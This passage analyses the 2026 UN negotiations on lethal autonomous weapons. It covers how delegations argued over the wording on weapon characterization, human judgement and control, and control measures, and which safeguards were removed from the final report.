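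The phrase "functionally integrated" met this concern, because parts can work as one system without being in one place. In the June 2026 version, which Sari (2026) quotes, the phrase described the technological components and no longer the whole combination. Russia wanted it to describe the combination again, so that the text clearly covered distributed systems. Mexico thought the phrase crucial for the same reason.

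The United States said the text did not work. The US delegation wanted to make clear that the system as a whole, not each component, identifies and selects targets. Australia added that the text was not meant to include decision-support software that only gives information to an autonomous weapon.

In den Bosch replaced the phrase with "operate together". According to the United Nations transcript, he said the new wording had the same meaning but avoided a technical expression that delegations understood differently and that sounded different in other languages. Most delegations that commented could accept it.

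### The "capable of" test

The chair's Monday draft also dropped the word "can". The United Kingdom and others wanted it back, while Greece and Israel preferred to describe components that operate together "to identify, select, and engage". With "can", the paragraph covers a weapon with an autonomous mode that its crew seldom uses, whereas a description of what the parts do might cover the weapon only when it is in that mode.

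The final text uses "is capable of". On 4 September the chair read out the group's understanding of this phrase, as recorded in the United Nations transcript. The test is what a system can do, not what it was designed to do or its primary function. He noted that the group had not adopted proposals such as India's "designed to". Being defensive therefore does not automatically exempt an air-defence system, although Czechia had wanted the text to avoid automatically including such systems.

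The same test helped with an argument over the word "lethal". The group's mandate concerns lethal weapons, and Russia wanted the opening sentence to refer to causing a person's death, arguing that the text would otherwise also cover attacks that only damaged infrastructure. Panama objected that humanitarian law protects civilians from injury as well as death, and asked whether an autonomous weapon would fall outside the text if a civilian lost a limb but survived.

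The chair's draft added "with lethal force", while Switzerland proposed just "with force". The final version refers to engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life", but "is capable of" also applies to this phrase. A separate subparagraph deals with uses that only injure people or damage objects. In den Bosch explained that the two passages together cover any system that can kill, whatever happens in a particular attack. The weapon in Panama's example would be covered if it could have killed. Weapons that cannot kill, such as some of the cyber weapons Belgium mentioned, seem not to be covered.

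### Who has chosen the target?

Nearly every autonomous weapon attacks something that a person has described in advance. Subparagraph (a) therefore separates describing a type of target from choosing an actual target. A system remains within the characterization if people only set a range of possible targets or their characteristics, but falls outside it if those who plan, decide on or carry out the attack determine the "specific target or specific group of targets".

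The argument was over the phrase "group of targets", which the ICRC feared could be read to include tanks in general. A weapon that searched an area for any tank and chose which one to destroy would then fall outside the description, even though the talks are about this kind of weapon. The ICRC proposed "group of specific targets", which would require people to identify each member. Bangladesh, Colombia and Panama agreed.

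Russia rejected that word order. In den Bosch did too, because if people had to identify every target individually, there would be no need to mention a group. Norway gave the example of an operator who picks out a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road without selecting each tank. In den Bosch was trying to cover cases like this. By contrast, "enemy vehicles" scattered across a battlefield would not be a specific group.

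Pakistan suggested another solution, saying it could accept the chair's wording if the record made clear that a group defined only by its characteristics did not count as a specific group. On the last evening, the chair put a similar understanding on record. Under it, a specific group is one that the people responsible for the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a category and the system decides what to hit within it, the system still falls under the characterization.

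This was a good use of a recorded understanding, since Russia did not have to accept different wording and Pakistan got an answer to its main concern. No delegation challenged the explanation when in den Bosch invited comments. But a chair's spoken explanation is weaker than a sentence in the report, because a government can disregard it more easily. Delegations that want to rely on it should also check the recording, because the UN produces these transcripts by automatic speech recognition and does not treat them as official records. The transcript of 31 August omits the word "not" from Mexico's version of this exclusion, which reverses its meaning.

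A person may also choose a target long before the weapon strikes. Ireland pointed out that the operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer a system operates. Brazil therefore wanted the exclusion to apply only if people had also determined the time and circumstances of the engagement. The chair tried adding "and the moment of engagement", and new problems appeared the next morning, as the United Nations transcript shows:

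- China noted that armed forces have used passively activated weapons since the First World War. Their operators cannot know the exact moment of engagement, so the addition could bring many non-autonomous weapons into the text.
- Israel wanted to delete the phrase because the person had already made the essential choice by selecting the target.
- The United Kingdom suggested "circumstances", and the United States suggested the "timing" of the attack.
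- Singapore replied that nobody can determine the circumstances of a future strike, only anticipate them. Brazil thought Singapore's wording would defeat the purpose, because an operator could still send out a weapon with little idea of what would happen.

In den Bosch warned on Monday that every added word was "a possible bone of contention". The understandings he read out on Friday did not address timing.

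### Aurel Sari's criticism

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari, an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, calls the result a mixed success. He doubts that "operating together" means the same as "functionally integrated".

His example is a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station would not be functionally integrated with it, but the two could well be said to operate together. In a modern network, one sensor may detect a target in the morning and another in the afternoon, while the software assigns the firing to whichever weapon is closest, so it may be impossible to say in advance which combination of parts is the autonomous weapon.

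Sari thinks the capability test makes this harder. Read literally, the paragraph might cover a sensor just because it could contribute to an autonomous attack. States that have joined Additional Protocol I might then have to legally review equipment that is not itself a weapon. He is unsure whether the group intended that result.

The text can also be read less literally. The final wording requires the combination, not each component, to be capable of finding and engaging a target, so a weather station alone would not qualify. This wording is close to what the United States had asked for. But Sari is right that the text does not settle when a useful source of data becomes part of a weapon. The understandings of 4 September did not settle it either, since they concerned capability and groups of targets.

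Another difficulty is that the opening sentence classifies a system by what it can do, while the exclusion depends on what people did in a particular attack. The same ship's gun may therefore be covered by the paragraph when its crew switches on the automatic mode, but excluded when they pick the target themselves. That could work for rules on use, but it is awkward for rules on development or purchase, which apply before anyone has planned an attack.

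These gaps are tolerable in a working description. Subparagraph (c) allows later changes, including decisions to add or exclude certain types of system, and Ireland had said it was futile to look for watertight wording before negotiations. But if states negotiate a binding instrument, officials will need to know which equipment they must review and which weapons they may not use, so the same arguments are likely to return.

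### The last evening

On Friday 4 September, the chair called delegates back to order, put paragraph 25 on the screen and read out the understandings in a formal session, so that they would be on record before the group adopted the text. Turkey then gave its own interpretation of the report, which it had planned to do after the adoption. Its delegate said the group was at "the threshold of consensus".

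The report was still unfinished, so In den Bosch proposed to suspend the meeting, "stop the clock" and reconvene the parties in another room at 19:30 to finish and adopt the report. Stopping the clock is a diplomatic fiction in which the session officially stays on its last day until the talks end. The parties had authorised the group to meet only until 4 September, so stopping the clock protected the result from the objection that the group had run out of time.

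The group adopted the report by consensus that night. Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September, and The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) also describes an overnight agreement. The official date of adoption is 4 September, the date given by in den Bosch when he presented the report to the parties.

The session ran past midnight, as it had in 2023, but this time the group kept a full set of elements. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced the agreement on Saturday, before the text was public, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

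## Negotiating the words on human judgement and control

Paragraph 25 settles which weapons the elements cover. Delegations also had to agree on what people must do when they use one, a question that Canada and Panama both treated as central to the final session. Most agreed that people must stay involved, but delegations disagreed about whether that involvement can end when someone activates the weapon, and about how freely each state may choose its safeguards.

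### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

Campaigners and many governments started from the phrase "meaningful human control", in which "meaningful" sets a minimum standard for that control. Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the GGE in March that a key part of such control is that users have a functional understanding of the system. An operator who presses a button without knowing what the weapon may hit would not meet that standard.

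Other phrases competed with it, including "significant control", "effective control" and "appropriate levels of human judgement", all listed by the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe. The last resembles the phrase in the first American version of the Political Declaration. Requiring judgement can be weaker than requiring control, because someone may exercise judgement in approving a weapon's use but be unable to affect the weapon afterwards. None of these phrases specifies how long a weapon may search or who can stop it.

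By May 2025 the chair was using the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will, the questions he sent delegations included whether this phrase acknowledged that people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance before the system selects a target. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reports that delegations were still debating what the term meant in September.

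The new adjective suited governments that did not want the same standard for both a gun defending a ship and a drone flying over a town. The drawback is that the armed force using the weapon also assesses the context. Sri Lanka later objected that militaries could cite "operational context" to lower the level of control when fighting became difficult.

Under the December 2025 draft (Box III, paragraph 6), human judgement and control "is needed to ensure" that a weapon's use and effects comply with international law. The draft does not separately ban using a weapon without them. Such a ban would make that use unlawful whatever the outcome. Because the draft treats control as a means of complying with other rules, a government could argue that an attack with no unlawful result must have had enough control.

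Belgium reminded the final session that "human judgement and control" was already a compromise for delegations, including its own, that had started from the phrase "meaningful human control". UNODA's programme for the same week lists a side event, co-organised by the group PEACEMOMO, on the retreat from the word "meaningful".

### Why the word order mattered

The July 2026 draft dropped "context-appropriate" and made clear that "human judgement and control" did not necessarily mean constant direct control. In August the chair suggested changing the phrase to "control and human judgement", so that "human" described only judgement instead of both nouns. The transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal* (2026) records how delegations reacted during one afternoon of the final session.

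Israel welcomed the change, saying the old phrase led readers to think of ongoing human control over a system's operation. In its view, people can exercise judgement without continuous supervision, through a weapon's design and operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon. Turkey recorded a similar understanding on the last evening, according to a United Nations transcript. It accepted the references to control and human judgement on the basis that they set no standard beyond existing humanitarian law and did not require constant direct control in every phase of use.

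The United Kingdom had a different reason. It pointed out that direct human mechanisms are only one of the many ways a state controls its forces and their equipment. The law requires a person to make certain judgements, such as weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage. Control measures then put those judgements into effect, and some work without anyone operating them at the time, such as software that stops a weapon from crossing a boundary.

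Pakistan replied that people also choose the boundary, the time limit and the target profile, so control is as human as judgement. If the text said only "control", a reader might conclude that a machine could control itself. Pakistan wanted judgement to come first because judgement determines what the law requires, and control puts that judgement into effect. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21, traces this distinction to a proposal Pakistan made in September 2025. Judgement covers questions such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm is excessive. Control is the ability to act on the answers by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target.

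China also asked for the original phrase and called human control a core element. This put it with Pakistan and Mexico, and against Israel, the United Kingdom and Australia. But China wanted to remove most of the specific limits from the list of measures that followed, so its support for the principle would have committed it to little in practice.

Other delegations were willing to compromise on the word order. Greece, Canada and Bulgaria preferred the old phrase but could accept the new one, because the chair's next sentence made clear that human beings exercise the control. Norway was very sceptical of the reversal because it already regarded the old phrase as a major concession, but it would consider the new one if the rest of the package kept the substance. In its statement to the session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*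 (2026), Human Rights Watch asked states to attach "human" to both nouns, but by then more depended on the chair's next sentence than on the word order.

### When is one decision enough?

In that sentence, humans exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine from the attack's anticipated effects that the use will comply with humanitarian law. The United Nations transcript shows that critics on both sides objected to it.

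Israel feared that the wording would require a human determination for every use, which it said humanitarian law does not demand. Norway feared that, under the same wording, a single determination before activation would always be enough. It cited the duty of constant care in Additional Protocol I, under which people must reassess an attack as circumstances change. Pakistan described a possible loophole in which a commander might satisfy the paragraph by deciding in good faith that the weapon will comply, even with no means of restraining what the weapon does next. Bangladesh did not want the word "indirectly" to make human involvement "merely remote or procedural". Sri Lanka opposed the word altogether, although it acknowledged the practical difficulties.

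The ICRC told delegates that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. The law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. On this view, a weapon may be acceptable without supervision if it operates for a few minutes in a small, empty area, and supervision may not be enough if the supervisor cannot tell what the weapon will do. The ICRC presented this as a consequence of existing rules, so governments that reject new law can accept it more easily.

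Ireland wanted people to retain the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Panama supported this, partly because investigators must be able to establish who is legally responsible if a strike turns out to be a war crime. Norway read out a modified version, which added that reassessment may be necessary when circumstances change.

Singapore said Ireland's wording seemed to require constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy. It thought a person was unlikely to have the time or mental capacity to intervene meaningfully in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. It also wanted the text to refer to "anticipated" effects, because the law judges people by what they could expect, not by perfect prediction. Finland added that every weapon has a point after which nobody can call off the attack, though an autonomous weapon's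 own software might still be able to abort it. It suggested deleting "throughout the operation of the system".

Norway replied to Singapore that the phrase does not require constant control. On its reading, if the law calls for a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply the result to the system at that point. This is the more convincing reading, and delegations could have met much of Singapore's concern by writing it into the text. It still restricts armed forces, because if they cannot reach a weapon after launch, they can use it only where they are unlikely to need a second judgement.

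The United States had also proposed that people give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including by measures taken beforehand. Pakistan welcomed this and thought the two sides were closer than they seemed. It saw the remaining difference as one between care and capacity, since a commander can act carefully and still be unable to change what the weapon does.

### Limits on the weapon and ways to stop it

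The chair listed measures to put these ideas into practice. They appear in Box III, paragraph 7 of the December draft, in paragraph 36 of the July draft, and in paragraph 38 of the August suggestions.

Some control measures limit from the start the types of target a weapon can engage and the area, duration and scale of an operation. People can also cap the number of engagements, so that the weapon must stop after a set number of strikes until someone authorises more. In August the chair removed this cap as a separate item because the "scale" of an operation already covered it. Norway, Nigeria, Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC wanted it back. Norway called the cap a very practical way to keep the results in line with what the commander intended. Denmark welcomed the deletion. China would have kept only the limit on types of target, because it considered limits on scale, duration and area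 too restrictive.

In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC also sought a stricter limit on targets. It asked for a new paragraph 36(b) bis in the July draft that would allow only military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships. It cited the December draft as an earlier version of this restriction, although paragraph 7E of that draft uses the looser term "military objects". A bus may be a military objective while it carries soldiers, so it could fit the December wording but not the ICRC's.

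Another measure would stop a weapon from substantially changing its mission parameters unless a person made or authorised the change. For example, software that had found nothing could not widen its search area without a person's approval. Israel wanted to prohibit only changes that would violate humanitarian law, because a system might update itself lawfully within limits that people had already set. China thought the measure might imply constant human control, and the United States found it problematic in both law and practice. Belgium thought the measure too weak because an employee of the manufacturer could approve the change, and wanted approval to come from a human operating the system.

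The last measure concerns the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon in time. An operator may do this by radio, or the weapon may shut itself down after a set period or when it loses its connection. The United States objected to the phrase "in a timely manner" because the law sets no abstract time limits for operating a weapon. It preferred wording based on the CCW's protocol on mines, under which forces would, to the extent feasible, neutralise a weapon that no longer served its military purpose.

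But a weapon can still serve its purpose after civilians have arrived nearby. The United States therefore offered a separate measure in response to Ireland's concern about long gaps between a decision and its effects. Forces would redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or monitor the weapon and intervene, again to the extent feasible. The offer was substantial, and its use of language from the GGE's 2019 report made it harder for others to dismiss.

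### Duties or options

In the December draft, states "should ensure" human judgement and control through the listed measures, "inter alia" (among others). The August version was more neutral, saying only that measures include the following. Norway called this "quite clever" because it made the list neither mandatory nor optional.

Bangladesh thought such wording could make essential safeguards optional and asked for clear obligations. Panama was open to Ireland's ideas for keeping the list compulsory, and Belgium wanted the measures to be mandatory but open to additions. Israel instead proposed that measures "can include, where appropriate" the items on the list. Australia could not support wording that required them in all circumstances, and Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations.

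When the CCW parties discussed the finished report a week later, Russia said that human control was important for compliance with the law but that states should decide its specific forms and methods, according to the United Nations transcript. A government that takes this view could choose the measures that suit its existing weapons. Pakistan had warned against treating the list as a menu, saying that if delegations could not make it mandatory, they should not make it optional either.

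The ICRC argued that autonomous weapons need every measure on the list, although the details will vary. It pointed out that the list sets no maximum area or time. A duty to limit duration might therefore mean ten minutes for one weapon and a day for another. This weakens the objection that mandatory wording would impose one solution on every situation.

The objection is stronger for stopping a weapon after launch, which may be physically impossible. The United States therefore considered intervention and deactivation necessary only where feasible. It considered three other measures always necessary for attacks: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. Feasibility would affect how thoroughly forces carried out these three, but not whether they did. The United States even called the chair's wording on limiting effects too weak,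 because it required only that someone "can" limit them.

Later negotiations could build on this division. But a government might buy a cheap weapon with no communications link and then say calling it back is not feasible. To prevent this, states would have to consider feasibility when they choose a weapon as well as when they use it.

### Case one: a missile 29 seconds away

Two worked examples show how much the wording matters. The distances and speeds below are illustrative.

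A ship's radar detects a missile 20 kilometres away, flying straight towards the ship at 680 metres per second, about twice the speed of sound. It will arrive in about 29 seconds (20,000 ÷ 680). Suppose the defence system needs 5 seconds to track and classify the missile. Its interceptor flies at 1,000 metres per second and must hit the missile at least 3 kilometres from the ship.

The missile reaches that distance after 25 seconds. The interceptor takes 3 seconds to get there, so the ship must fire by the 22nd second. After classification, a person has at most 17 seconds to check the display and approve or veto the shot. If four missiles arrive together, the person has about 4 seconds for each.

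The most useful decisions therefore come earlier, when an officer switches on the automatic mode and chooses the sector it covers, how long it stays on, and the speed and course of objects it may engage. These limits can also give the crew time for judgement. An airliner on the same course at 250 metres per second would take 80 seconds to arrive. If the officer sets the system to fire automatically only at much faster objects and refer slower ones to the crew, the crew would have about a minute to decide.

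Once the mode is on, the crew can suspend it if the situation changes. They may be too late to stop an interceptor already in the air, but they can prevent the next launch.

### Case two: a two-hour search

Suppose a commander sends a munition to search 100 square kilometres for two hours and destroy a mobile missile launcher. The commander sets the target profile, the boundary and the time limit, but does not know which vehicle the munition will find.

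A truck travelling at 50 kilometres per hour crosses the square in 12 minutes. The traffic could change completely ten times before the search ends, so what the commander knew at launch may soon be out of date. After 50 minutes, a report arrives that a convoy of displaced families is driving into the area. An operator with a working link can call off the munition at any time before its final dive, but if the enemy is jamming the link, only the limits set beforehand and any automatic shutdown still work.

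The commander could instead have allowed a search of 4 square kilometres for 20 minutes. Area multiplied by time is 200 square kilometre-hours for the first plan and about 1.3 for the second. If civilian vehicles that resemble the launcher were spread evenly, the munition would have roughly 150 times less opportunity to encounter one. The smaller, shorter search may also miss the launcher, which is why armed forces resist fixed limits.

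A munition that destroys itself on impact can strike only once. A cap on engagements matters more if a commander releases twenty of them, because one decision could then lead to twenty strikes.

| Wording | Air defence | Two-hour search |
|---|---|---|
| "Meaningful human control" | Acceptable if the crew understands and can limit the system. Approval of every shot could defeat the defence against several missiles | Hard to satisfy if civilians may enter the area and nobody can call the munition back |
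| December 2025 draft: "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Limits set before activation, plus the ability to switch the system off | Limits on targets, area, time and number of strikes, but no maximum. A timer might be enough for deactivation |
| August 2026 suggestions: control "directly or indirectly, provided they determine" | A decision when the crew switches on the automatic mode is probably enough | A decision at launch might be enough, even though the facts change after 50 minutes |
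| Ireland's proposal, as Norway interprets it | The crew must be able to suspend the system when new facts require it, but need not be able to stop every interceptor | The commander needs a way to act on the report, or must plan a search short enough to make such news unlikely |
| US proposal on intervention | The crew suspends or redirects the system where feasible | An operator calls off the munition where feasible, so jamming might excuse a failure to do so |

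The different wordings lead to similar arrangements for air defence. Singapore's example is a good argument against requiring approval of each shot, but Ireland had not asked for that. The wording matters much more for the search, where there is time for a second decision and the armed force must choose whether to provide the means to carry it out.

### The adopted paragraphs beside the December draft

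The reversed phrase prevailed in the final report, document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. According to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch presented the report and described a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". He said the report also specifies how people exercise this control and judgement, and lists relevant measures.

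Hankyoreh 21 compared the final report, published on 14 September, with the June draft and found that the limit on the number of engagements and the rule on human approval for changed mission parameters had been removed. The table lists these findings, and the deletions that Human Rights Watch reported, beside the December clauses. It does not reproduce the adopted wording, so anyone drafting from these paragraphs will need the official document.

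| December 2025 draft | Adopted report, as described |
|---|---|
| Box III, para. 5: use only in accordance with IHL, including distinction, proportionality and precautions | Affirms that IHL applies and contains related rules on use |
| Box III, para. 6: "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure compliance with international law, in particular IHL | Control and human judgement to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict |
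| No separate clause on direct and indirect control | Specifies how people exercise control and human judgement |
| Box III, para. 7, opening: states "should ensure" this through measures that include those listed | Contains relevant measures; their exact legal force depends on the official wording |
| 7A: responsible chain of command; human assessment of legal obligations; due regard for ethics | Reference to ethics removed; no reported deletion of the chain of command |
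| 7B: effects that users can anticipate and control, with limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements | Number of engagements removed; no reported deletion of the other limits |
| 7C: no significant change to mission parameters without human intervention | Rule requiring a person to make or approve substantial changes removed |
| 7D: timely deactivation and/or a self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation mechanism | No reported deletion |
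| 7E: a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects | The July draft had already dropped the restriction on targets |
| Box III, para. 8: take the rules and measures into account in design, development and use | References to design and development removed |
| Box IV, para. 3: context-appropriate human judgement and control across the life cycle | Measures to reduce risk at various stages of the life cycle |

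The paragraph numbers changed with each version. The August suggestions dealt with mission parameters in 38(c), but a few hours before the adoption, Turkey cited a paragraph 36(d) on them. Turkey understood 36(d) to allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within limits that a person had already authorised. Some provision on mission parameters was therefore still in the text that evening. The group may have deleted it before the adoption or kept a version without the requirement for human approval.

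Turkey also listed paragraphs that used "must", but did not include paragraph 36. The list was not exhaustive, so the omission is only weak evidence that the measures are not duties.

Accounts of the legal standard also differ. Human Rights Watch says the group narrowed it from all international law to humanitarian law alone. The phrase that in den Bosch quoted is broader and matches a US proposal from the session. Australia thought the US wording would also cover the law of state responsibility, and Norway thought it would cover human rights law to the extent that it applies in armed conflict. Israel wanted to refer only to humanitarian law but was willing to consider the US wording. Each side could therefore keep its own view of which other laws apply.

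Some of the deletions came late. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards' from UN*, relays a report that US and Russian diplomats reworked the text intensively in the last 15 hours. The report relies on anonymous sources but is consistent with Austria's complaint about last-minute changes.

For the commander in the second case, the provisions removed from the text matter more than the changes in word order. No reported change removed the limits on area and time, which best protect civilians when the link fails. But the adopted measures no longer list a cap on the number of strikes, and they would not require a person's approval before a munition's software widens its own search.

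## Judging the September 2026 report: its other rules, its gaps and its legal weight

People who followed the final session closely disagree about the report it produced, document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, called the agreed elements "a monumental result" when he presented them to the CCW parties, according to the United Nations transcript. Nicole van Rooijen, who heads Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters that three years of work had been "substantially diluted in the last hours", as Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* reports. Five questions help in judging this text or any other agreed text on weapons:

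1. What does it cover? A rule on using a weapon does not reach the company that makes it or the government that sells it.
2. Who must act? It may be a state, a commander or any party to a conflict, which includes armed groups.
3. Is it a duty or an option? "Must" and "shall" normally express duties, while "should", "can" and "where appropriate" leave room to do less.
4. Is it new, or does it restate existing law? A restatement can still help if it explains what an old rule means for a new weapon.
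5. Can anyone check compliance? Outsiders need something to look at, such as a published procedure or a record of the attack.

For example, the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 says states should "implement measures to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The sentence covers a real danger and is addressed to states. But "should" and "as much as possible" make it close to optional, and no outsider could tell whether a state had done enough. It still adds to existing law, because no treaty on the conduct of war mentions automation bias.

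### The law that applies, and what it prohibits

The elements begin with general statements about the law. According to the December draft, IHL governs all weapons, whatever their technology, and its obligations fall on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines". If no treaty covers a case, custom, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect civilians and combatants. The CCW's preamble already contains this last statement.

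In den Bosch made one change to these paragraphs on 3 September, removing a reference to technology from paragraph 27 because some rules apply only to particular weapons, according to the United Nations transcript. The change matters little, since governments agree that IHL applies to autonomous weapons. The paragraphs restate existing law and are useful mainly for answering a government that claims this law does not fit new weapons.

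The prohibitions in the December draft concern use. Nobody may use an autonomous weapon that by its nature causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate or is otherwise impossible to use lawfully. Nobody may direct one at civilians or civilian objects, or use one if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances.

The rule on effects is the most useful of these. Suppose an army has tested a weapon only in open desert, and a commander wants to use it in a town. The weapon may be lawful in the desert, but the commander cannot anticipate what it will do among parked cars and market stalls, so using it in the town would break the rule. Additional Protocol I already prohibits attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. The word "anticipated" adds a requirement that the user have a reasonable idea beforehand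 of what the weapon will do.

In August the ICRC named this rule, then paragraph 32, as one that states had to keep. It appears to have stayed in the report, because accounts of the final session do not mention its removal and Turkey cited a paragraph 32 containing the word "must" on the last evening.

Switzerland described the whole text as a "two-tier approach", which prohibits some systems and regulates the rest. The prohibition adds little to existing law. It does not name any type of autonomous weapon that states must give up, and the weapons it covers, those that nobody can use lawfully, were already unlawful to use.

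### Legal review, testing and training

Under the December draft, states should review new autonomous weapons when they study, develop, acquire or adopt them, to determine whether international law would prohibit their use "in some or all circumstances". This closely follows the duty in Additional Protocol I. The draft is more specific than the Protocol about modifications, which states should also review if they significantly affect how a weapon finds and engages targets, or its expected effects. This matters for weapons that depend on software, because an update can change how they behave without any visible change.

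States would share their review practices only voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. A foreign government might therefore learn that a state has a review procedure, but not why a particular weapon passed it.

On testing, the July 2026 draft called for trials in realistic and variable operational environments. It also required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. Paragraph 39(c) combined these two qualities with traceability and explainability. The terms overlap, but they are not the same:

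- A predictable weapon does what its users expect in the place where they use it.
- A reliable weapon performs consistently.
- A traceable weapon leaves a record from which investigators can reconstruct what happened.
- An explainable weapon lets people understand why it treated something as a target.

A weapon that picks out the right type of vehicle in 98 of 100 trials is fairly reliable in those conditions, even if nobody knows which features its software relies on. But if it relies on the colour of the paint, the trials are a poor guide to how it will perform in a country where the vehicles are painted differently. The ICRC linked paragraph 39(c) to the rule on anticipated effects for this reason. That rule forbids a commander to attack without a sound basis for predicting the effects, and paragraph 39(c) would have required states to supply the evidence.

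Some delegations objected that the four terms were not agreed legal terms and that governments understood them differently. That was a reasonable argument against calling them existing law, but a weaker one for leaving them out of a document that also contains good practice. The final report keeps a more general requirement, which in den Bosch described as ensuring that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. The report does not specify what evidence that understanding must be based on.

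Under the training rules in the December draft, operators and their superiors should receive guidance and instructions consistent with IHL, and should learn what a weapon's autonomous functions can and cannot do in the conditions they expect. States should also provide interfaces that people can understand. No account of the last week reports that the training rules were dropped. They go further than the general instruction in the law that armed forces already have to give, but they set no standard that an operator must reach.

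### Responsibility and accountability

The December draft repeats the GGE's guiding principle that people, not machines, remain responsible. It adds that states "must" ensure individual accountability, take steps to prevent and suppress violations, and have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may have violated IHL.

On 3 September, In den Bosch reworded paragraphs 45 and 46 of the draft to reflect differences between states' legal obligations. He also cut paragraph 46 to its essence so that it would not interfere in "internal matters". He did not name the paragraph's subject, but the description fits the duty to investigate incidents.

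In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed the principle but argued that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. Accountability also depends on evidence. If a weapon hits an ambulance, investigators need to know whether the operator set the wrong boundary, a sensor failed or the software misread the vehicle. Without traceability they may not be able to tell, and a state could truthfully report that it had investigated and found nobody at fault. *Pathways to Action*, the voluntary text from the 2026 REAIM summit, recommends audit trails, so it is stronger on this point than the GGE's report.

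The table applies the five questions to these rules. Its entries on duties and options rely mainly on the December wording and on Turkey's remarks about the 4 September text.

| What it covers | Who must act | Duty or option | New or existing law | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application of IHL | States, parties to a conflict, individuals | Duty | Existing | Conduct in war, after the event |
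| Prohibited uses | Anyone using the weapon | Duty | Mostly existing, with more detail on anticipating effects | The damage, but rarely what the user expected |
| Legal review | States | "Must", but Turkey reads it as limited to each state's own obligations | Existing for parties to Additional Protocol I | Whether a procedure exists, if the state publishes it |
| Testing and bias | States | Mostly "should" | Adds practical detail | Very little without test data |
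| Training and guidance | States | "Should" | Partly existing | Manuals and courses, if public |
| Accountability and investigation | States and individuals | Several duties | Mostly existing | Trials and published inquiries |

The answers to the last question are the weakest. The CCW has no inspectors, and no account of the report mentions any arrangement for one government to examine another's weapons. Outsiders will usually have to rely on the remains of a weapon, victims' testimony and what the user's government chooses to release.

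### What disappeared in the last week

The elements ran from paragraph 25 to paragraph 46 in the July draft and to at least paragraph 47 in the revised draft of 3 September. By the following evening, however, Turkey was citing paragraph 46(a) as part of the recommendations that follow the elements. At least two paragraphs had therefore been removed or merged with others in about a day and a half.

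| Subject | What changed | Who asked for it, as far as is known |
|---|---|---|
| Making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | In den Bosch deleted the paragraph on 3 September | Delegations that rejected "shall"; he did not name them |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Still in the draft on 3 September, with an added explanation; absent from the final report | The United States and Russia, according to press reports |
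| Ethical considerations | Deleted | No delegation named |
| Design and development | References deleted | No delegation named |
| The wider body of international law | Narrowed to the law applicable in armed conflict | The United States proposed the wording, with support from Canada and the United Kingdom; Israel wanted IHL alone |
| National accountability measures | Reworded and shortened | Delegations with different legal obligations; none named |

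Two of the measures on human control also disappeared: the cap on the number of engagements and human approval for changes to a weapon's mission.

The remaining prohibitions concern the user, so a government that sells another country a weapon that cannot comply with IHL can answer that it has not used it. The deleted paragraph on manufacture and transfer would have closed this gap. In the December version, a state could keep such weapons only for training and for developing countermeasures, could keep no more than it needed for those purposes, and had to destroy them afterwards. Armenia regretted that the revised draft did not address transfers or the risk of weapons ending up in the wrong hands.

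It is fairly clear when the wording on predictability and reliability changed. At midday on 3 September, Armenia was still welcoming the safeguards on reliability and bias. Yu relays an anonymously sourced report that, during the final 15 hours, US and Russian diplomats deleted the requirement to operate these weapons in a "predictable and reliable" manner. But the decisive meetings were informal, so no public transcript shows who proposed each deletion.

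IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) needs more caution. It cites *The Washington Post* as reporting that the two countries forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. The December draft contains no such general requirement, and one would be odd because an autonomous weapon engages targets without a person approving each one. The report may be referring to the provision on changes to a weapon's mission, or to human assessment of the legal consequences of its functions. Losing either would matter, but neither would require a person to approve every target.

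The United States gave a legal reason for its approach on 3 September. Its delegate wanted the text to state legal principles accurately and clearly mark anything that was not a legal principle, because states belong to different treaties. He thought the text already handled the balance between prohibitions and regulation well. The legal reason could explain the narrower reference to international law, but not why reliability had to be removed entirely when the text could have presented it as good practice.

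Le Poidevin reports, citing two diplomats, that the United States also formally approached at least six countries outside the meetings to seek support for its position on the draft. One of the diplomats saw this as a sign that it was trying to reach consensus. That is plausible, since a government planning to block the report would have had less need of allies on its wording.

### A ban on weapons that target people

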